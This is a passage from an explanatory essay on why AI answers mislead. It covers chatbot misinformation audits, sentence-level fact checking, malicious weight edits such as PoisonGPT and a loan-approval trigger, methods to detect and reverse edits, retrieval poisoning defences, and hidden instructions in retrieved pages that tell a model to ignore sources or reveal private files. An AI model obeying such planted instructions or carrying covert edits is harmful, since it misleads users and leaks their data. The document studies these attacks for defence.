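The news brand cited in an answer may affect users' trust more than the content of the cited page. A second survey, described by Reeves (2026) in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, found that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. If so, Gemini's tendency to credit broadcasters with claims they may never have made could mislead people who have good reason to trust those broadcasters.

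Higher trust is useful only when the answer is right. Ding and colleagues measured trust but not whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, so their experiment can't show whether citations improve people's judgement. Researchers could test that by giving people a mixture of true and false answers, with and without links, and counting how many false ones they reject.

### When search brings in falsehoods

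Search can also expose a model to false claims that it would otherwise decline to discuss. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news. Its testers ask about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then in a way designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). In its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard counts repeating the claim as misinformation even if the chatbot adds a warning.

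NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent news but also led them to unreliable sites.

The table adds two audits, from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* and NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

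| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Whether falsehoods or correct refutations rose more depends on the starting month. Between August 2024 and August 2025, falsehoods rose by 17 points and refutations by 14. Measured from the first audit, falsehoods rose by 5 points and refutations by 24. Chatbots refuted more false claims in August 2025 than at either starting point, which the headline about doubling leaves out. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also notes that web access and fewer refusals made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

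NewsGuard's audits don't isolate the effect of search, since it didn't run the same chatbots with search turned off. The claims also change from one audit to the next, and with only ten claims, a couple of hard ones can shift the result. A third of the prompts imitate people who are trying to produce falsehoods and so aren't misled by the answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts as realistic, which is fair for measuring misuse but less so for estimating the risk to an ordinary user. NewsGuard may also profit if AI companies decide they need ratings of news sites. Its more recent *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

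NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a later experiment that NewsGuard helped to run, compared six chatbots with web access to four search engines, using 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average the chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a story unchallenged less often than the search engines did. NPR used a lenient standard for the search engines, counting one as failing only if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood.

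The summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and, overall, worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries refuted most of the stories, but Bing's failed on most of them. The experiment tested only state propaganda that NewsGuard had already investigated, so fact-checks were more likely to exist than they would be for a rumour about a ferry company. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which AI tools were wrong more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published corrections.

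Some chatbots added a warning that a hurried reader could easily miss. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its warning that it couldn't find official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. A user who clicked through to look for the magazine's report would have been more likely to discover the hoax.

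### Unread links and misplaced trust

Links may do more than editing to encourage the misplaced trust that Pinter and Elhadad feared, since users see the links but seldom hear about edits. Someone who reads that Osei runs Norvale and doesn't open the link has no more evidence than someone who was given no link. They will probably feel more certain, though, so an unopened link could be worse than no link at all.

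People other than the user can also open the links. The EBU's journalists could identify a satirical column as the source of a claim about Tesla, and Xu and colleagues could count the claims that no cited page supported. If a model had produced the same sentences from edited weights, an auditor could have marked them right or wrong but would have struggled to find where the mistakes came from. Retrieval is therefore easier to repair, because an operator who learns that a satirical site is causing errors can remove it from the search.

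Audits help users only if companies act on them, and they may address only the failures they are shown. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. That protects people who later ask the same questions, but not those who ask about a different hoax.

Auditing popular questions also reveals little about an answer that only one person will see. If thousands of people read the same false article about Norvale, one of them may notice the error and complain. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so the user who gets the wrong name may be the only person who could have checked it. Links therefore protect the minority who open them directly, and everyone else less well and more slowly.

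### Checking sentence by sentence

Software can do some of the checking before an answer reaches the user. The method Xu and colleagues used for their audit shows how.

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims. "Osei, who joined in 2019, took over in April" becomes one claim about 2019 and another about April.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "he" with "Daniel Osei".
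3. It compares the claim with the full text of the cited pages and picks out the passage that bears on it.
4. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the pages.

A chatbot could then delete the unsupported claims or flag them for the user, at the cost of more computation and a longer wait.

The checker also makes mistakes. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. The first step, extracting claims, was less reliable. In 100 overviews it produced 1,379 claims, nearly all of them sound, but missed 273 other facts, about one in six of the total. An answer could therefore contain unchecked facts even if every extracted claim passed. HallOumi's main weakness was false alarms. It rejected 16 of the 67 statements that people considered supported, and users who see many false alarms may learn to ignore the warnings.

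A simpler improvement is to link to the exact passage. Some of Google's links already include a fragment of the cited text, so the browser can jump to the right sentence. This makes checking quicker, though users could miss a qualification in the next paragraph.

None of these methods shows whether the answer came from the supporting page, since the system may have found the page after the model wrote the answer, as in Ding's experiment. Agnoli and colleagues suspect that something similar might explain why citations were unrelated to accuracy, but they would need to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to find out.

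An operator can run that comparison on its own system by removing the press release and asking the question again, or by changing the name in it and seeing whether the answer changes too. A user who only wants to know who runs Norvale needs a reliable page that supports the answer, but the operator has to know whether to correct a wrong name in the documents or in the weights.

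## Tampering with weights and tampering with documents

Some wrong answers result from deliberate tampering. Suppose a rival wants travellers to believe that Norvale's ferries failed a safety inspection that they actually passed. The rival could edit the claim into a model's weights and give the model away, or publish the claim where chatbots will find it. The danger of each depends on who has the necessary access, how many users the falsehood reaches, whether they can notice it, and whether anyone can undo it.

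### Giving away an altered model

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, argue that the methods for correcting models are also well suited to corrupting them. Free software libraries contain most of these methods, with worked examples, so an attacker needs little skill. Editing also takes little time and data. Ten edits to a model with 7 billion weights take almost 170 seconds with MEMIT, or less than 7 with MEND once someone has trained its editor network. Fine-tuning usually needs at least a hundred examples, whereas most of these methods need only one per fact. The edited model runs as fast as before and gives mostly the same answers.

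The rival doesn't need access to anyone else's computer, because people can download a model from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, change it and upload it again. Nobody checks that the new version came from the training its publisher describes. Youssef and colleagues imagine a model that summarizes news better than the original but also contains a few malicious edits.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J to spread a falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change. According to the AI Incident Database, the model credited the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin with the first Moon landing. They published it under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the lab that made the original. They wrote on its page that the model was for research, but not that they had altered it to spread a falsehood.

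Edits can also change how a model behaves. In an example from Youssef and colleagues, a bank uses a model to judge loan applications, and an attacker edits it to approve any application that contains certain words. They also describe experiments in which inserting one biased sentence into a model made it more biased about other groups, and inserting one unethical answer made it give more unethical answers on other topics.

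### Why a few edits are enough

Editing can be a useful weapon even if the edits are shallow and damaging. Youssef and colleagues defend this view by arguing that researchers have fixed the worst failures. That is only partly true of long series of edits, but an attacker needs to plant only one claim, while a maintainer may have thousands of facts to update. An attacker can also accept a lower success rate. An edit that works on only six out of ten related questions is enough to spread a lie, though it would be a bad correction.

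*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far planted falsehoods affect a model's reasoning. The table gives the range across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Measure | Before editing | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to the edited question | 21–24% | 87–99% | 72–99% |
| False answer to a closely related question | 22–26% | 54–58% | 39–56% |
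| Answer to a multi-step question that follows from the falsehood | 15–22% | 18–24% | 16–22% |
| Unrelated answers left unchanged | – | 41–50% | 37–44% |

False answers scored surprisingly high even before editing, perhaps because the scoring gave credit for partial matches. The edits hardly affected multi-step reasoning. A model with the inspection story in its weights might repeat it when asked directly but still recommend Norvale to a family planning a trip.

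Mao and colleagues conclude that such edits are hard to detect because the model keeps its general abilities. After five ROME edits that planted misinformation, Llama 3 8B lost at most 1.3 points on any of four general tests. But in the main experiment, ROME and MEMIT changed at least half of the answers that should have stayed the same. A tester who asked about the right subjects would probably notice a problem, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know which subjects to try.

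The paper also tests IKE, a method that puts the false fact in the prompt without changing the weights. IKE raised the multi-step score by 16 to 30 points, compared with about 1 to 5 points for ROME and MEMIT on the same models. A false document may therefore corrupt a chain of reasoning more than a false edit does, provided the model reads it. The paper's results for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, where the falsehood reached up to 70% of multi-step answers, also come from text in the prompt, so they don't show what would happen if someone altered those models' weights.

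An attacker with more money could train a model on thousands of synthetic documents, which plants a claim much more deeply. Youssef and colleagues also respond to the objection that ordinary models already contain errors and bias. They argue that many checks test for broad patterns, which a targeted edit need not produce. This seems right, since one false claim about a ferry company wouldn't change a model's score on a test for bias.

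### Finding an edit

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, presents a classifier that uses a model's hidden states and output probabilities to detect whether a given fact was edited. On one set of ROME edits to GPT-J, it caught 97.4% of the edited facts, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged had been edited. It did worse on learned editors, with F1 scores, which combine those two rates, between 54% and 81%. F1 fell to 7% in one case where the test and training facts came from different datasets.

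Even the best result would be hard to use on a model with only a few bad edits. The test seems to have contained about as many edited facts as unedited ones, in which case the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. An auditor who checked 100,000 facts, five of them edited, would get about 1,400 false alarms along with the five edited facts. The auditor would then have to separate harmful edits from legitimate updates. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024), the best classifier for sorting edits by type was wrong 13.8% of the time.

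*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method that needs no list of suspect facts. It trains another part of the model to produce the planted answer from the edited matrix. The method recovered that answer for 96% of ROME edits to Llama 3 and 91% of those to Qwen2.5, but for fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit edits, which leave a fainter trace.

### Reversing an edit

The same paper reverses edits by breaking the altered matrix into directions, as the studies of collapse did, and deleting the strongest, where ROME edits tend to concentrate. The method needs no information about the edit and didn't reduce Llama 3's scores on six general tests. For AlphaEdit edits, however, it worked best when it deleted more than 2,000 directions.

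Other researchers reverse edits with a mask, a list of weights to switch off. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained one mask on many edits at once. It also reversed edits to facts it had not been trained on, so different edits must rely partly on the same weights. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT make later layers attend too much to the new answer, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

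In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) made an edited model give its old answer without changing its weights. They learned a short prefix to place before the question. One version of the prefix consists of artificial input numbers, and the other is ordinary text that a user could paste into a chat window.

| Method | What it requires | Original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|
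| Deleting strong directions | The edited weights | ROME edits: 94% in GPT-2 XL, 80% in Llama 3, 63% in Qwen2.5; AlphaEdit edits: 64% in Llama 3 |
| Mask (Holmov and colleagues) | The edited weights and examples of other edits | 60–78% |
| Prefix of numbers (Baser and colleagues) | Examples of edits, and the original model during training | 80% |
| Prefix of text (Baser and colleagues) | Examples of edits and the edited weights during training, but only a chat window afterwards | 49% |

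The prefix may do more than cancel edits, because it also raised factual recall in unedited models by a relative 54%. Training either version requires examples of edited facts with their original answers, which someone who has only a suspect model may not have.

Deleting the strongest directions in the weights also removes legitimate corrections. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only chosen edits. In a test with ROME and GPT-2 XL, their method preserved 74% of the answers to the other edited facts, compared with 21% when the directions were deleted entirely. The method requires someone to have already found the bad edits.

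An operator who still has the original file can reload it, which is more reliable than any of these methods. That doesn't help a newspaper that chose the altered model because it summarizes news better, since there may be no clean version that does this as well.

Reversing edits can also create a problem for honest operators. If an operator edited a model to stop it repeating the false claim about Ingrid Moe, someone else might recover the claim from the edit. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that the changes to the weights can reveal the data an edit was meant to protect. The paper offers a way to disguise the changes, but also suggests that regulators require edits to be auditable. Those goals conflict, because a disguise that protects Moe could also hide the rival's edit.

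### False passages in a document collection

The rival can't normally edit the weights behind ChatGPT, but can publish a web page. A company's own document collection is harder to tamper with, though an employee, a supplier or a customer who uploads files may be able to add to it.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat a wrong answer when an attacker adds five passages supporting it to the documents they look up. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4o's responses contained the wrong answer 23% to 40% of the time, and Llama-2-13B's 77% to 87%. The attacker knew the exact question in advance, whereas a real attacker would have to guess it.

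Their defence uses the fact that passages written to push one claim tend to resemble one another. It fetches ten passages instead of five, drops near-copies, and groups the rest by similarity. Each group of three or more gets a suspicion score, which is roughly

$$S = \cos(q, \mu) \times \log(n+1) \times \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here $q$ is the list of numbers for the question, $\mu$ is the average list for the group, $n$ is the number of passages, and $\sigma$ is their average distance from $\mu$. Suppose five forum posts about Norvale's failed inspection have a cosine of 0.9 and a $\sigma$ of 0.3, while three newspaper articles about the real result have a cosine of 0.8 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5. The posts score 5.4 and the articles 2.2, so the program deletes the posts.

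This cut the rate for both models to between 0% and 8%. Against an attacker who knew the defence and varied the passages, the rate fell only from 77% to 23%. The filter can't distinguish coordinated lies from honest agreement. When the researchers added differently worded versions of correct passages to a clean collection, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If several newspapers reported in similar words that Norvale had passed, the filter might delete their reports and leave the rival's post. It would also leave one or two false pages in place, because it only deletes groups of at least three.

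Jiao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false phrase appeared anywhere in the answer, so their attack rates need careful interpretation. In one test, GPT-5 with the filter had an attack success rate of 13%, yet 99% of its answers contained the right answer. At least 12% must therefore have contained both, and the model may have mentioned the falsehood only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separate mentioning a claim from endorsing it, and find that the choice of which to count can change which defence looks best. They also find that defences can introduce false answers that the undefended system didn't give. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, an older defence called InstructRAG raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 23–40% to 78–87%.

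Other defences act earlier. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) changes the search so that manipulated passages rank lower. An attack that succeeded up to 90% of the time against one search model succeeded at most 6% of the time with these methods. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also lists checking a document's source before adding it to the collection, limiting how much a passage can influence the answer, and restricting who may retrieve what.

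### Hidden instructions and safety training

A planted page can contain an instruction to the model as well as a false statement. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved page as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in the page as if the user had written it. A false statement about Norvale mostly affects answers about Norvale, but an attacker could instruct the model to ignore every other page or, if the system can open private files, to reveal them. The survey lists loss of confidentiality among the aims of attacks on retrieval systems. A user who opens the page may not see the instruction, because a page can include text that a browser doesn't display.

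Text in the context can also weaken safety training. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which Canyu Chen and others used IKE, which only adds text to the prompt, to get bias and misinformation past the safety training of several models. Those prompts were deliberate attacks, so the result doesn't show that ordinary retrieved documents have the same effect. But it means an operator can't assume that a model that passed its safety tests without retrieval is also safe with retrieval.

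The two kinds of tampering can reinforce each other. Youssef and colleagues describe another experiment, in which edited models in a simulated community passed false claims to unedited ones in conversation. The claims lasted longer when the unedited models looked up old chats.

### Websites written for machines

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of sites based in Moscow. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network's sites, about 150 in total, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. They mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) adds that the network relies heavily on machine translation and targets more than eighty countries and regions. According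 to NewsGuard, quoted in Meduza (2025), the network targets what chatbots retrieve, not human readers.

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported asking ten chatbots about the network's false claims. According to Riddle Russia, the chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of cases, declined to answer in 18% and debunked them in 48%. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's sites. Since 34% of 450 is 153, at least 97 of the false answers had no such link. Some of those false claims may have come from elsewhere, because the network mostly repeats claims that other outlets also publish.

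But when researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern tested four chatbots in 2025, the chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sites and repeated their false claims even less often. They referred to the network almost only when asked narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers suggest that the problem is a shortage of reliable pages rather than an abundance of false ones. If so, Norvale is an easier target than the war in Ukraine, because the rival's page might be the only one that mentions the ferry inspection.

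Blocking the network's sites wouldn't stop its claims from reaching a chatbot through other sites. DFRLab reports that Wikipedia articles have used Pravda pages as sources, so a chatbot could repeat a Pravda claim and cite Wikipedia, which most users trust.

### Who is exposed

| | Altered weights | A company's documents | The public web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it? | Anyone who can persuade others to use a model, or an insider | Anyone who can add a file | Anyone with a website |
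| How many users does it reach? | All users of that copy who ask about the subject | The company's users who ask about the subject | Users of any assistant that finds the page |
| Can they notice? | Rarely, since there is no source | If the system shows its sources | If they open the link and doubt the page |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by reloading a clean model; otherwise only in part | Yes, by deleting the file and its copies | The assistant's operator can block the site, but not every copy |

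People who run downloaded models are the most exposed to altered weights. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that most people use commercial chatbots, but note that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves. An article written with an altered model could reach millions of readers who don't know a model was involved. People who run these models can protect themselves fairly well by downloading only from the original developer. For modified versions, Youssef and colleagues want sites to verify how the publisher made the changes, and suggest badges for publishers who disclose their edits.

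Users of a company's chatbot depend on its operator for both the model and the documents. They can't inspect the weights, and may never see which file an answer came from. For them, a poisoned file is probably the more likely threat, because far more people can add a document than can replace a model. A poisoned file is also easier to fix if the operator records who added what.

Users of public assistants face little risk from strangers editing the weights, though an employee with access could do it. They face a much greater risk from planted pages, particularly on obscure subjects. The content of those pages can also end up in the weights without any editing if a developer includes them in the training text for its next model. The assistant could then repeat the inspection story even if the rival's site were blocked.
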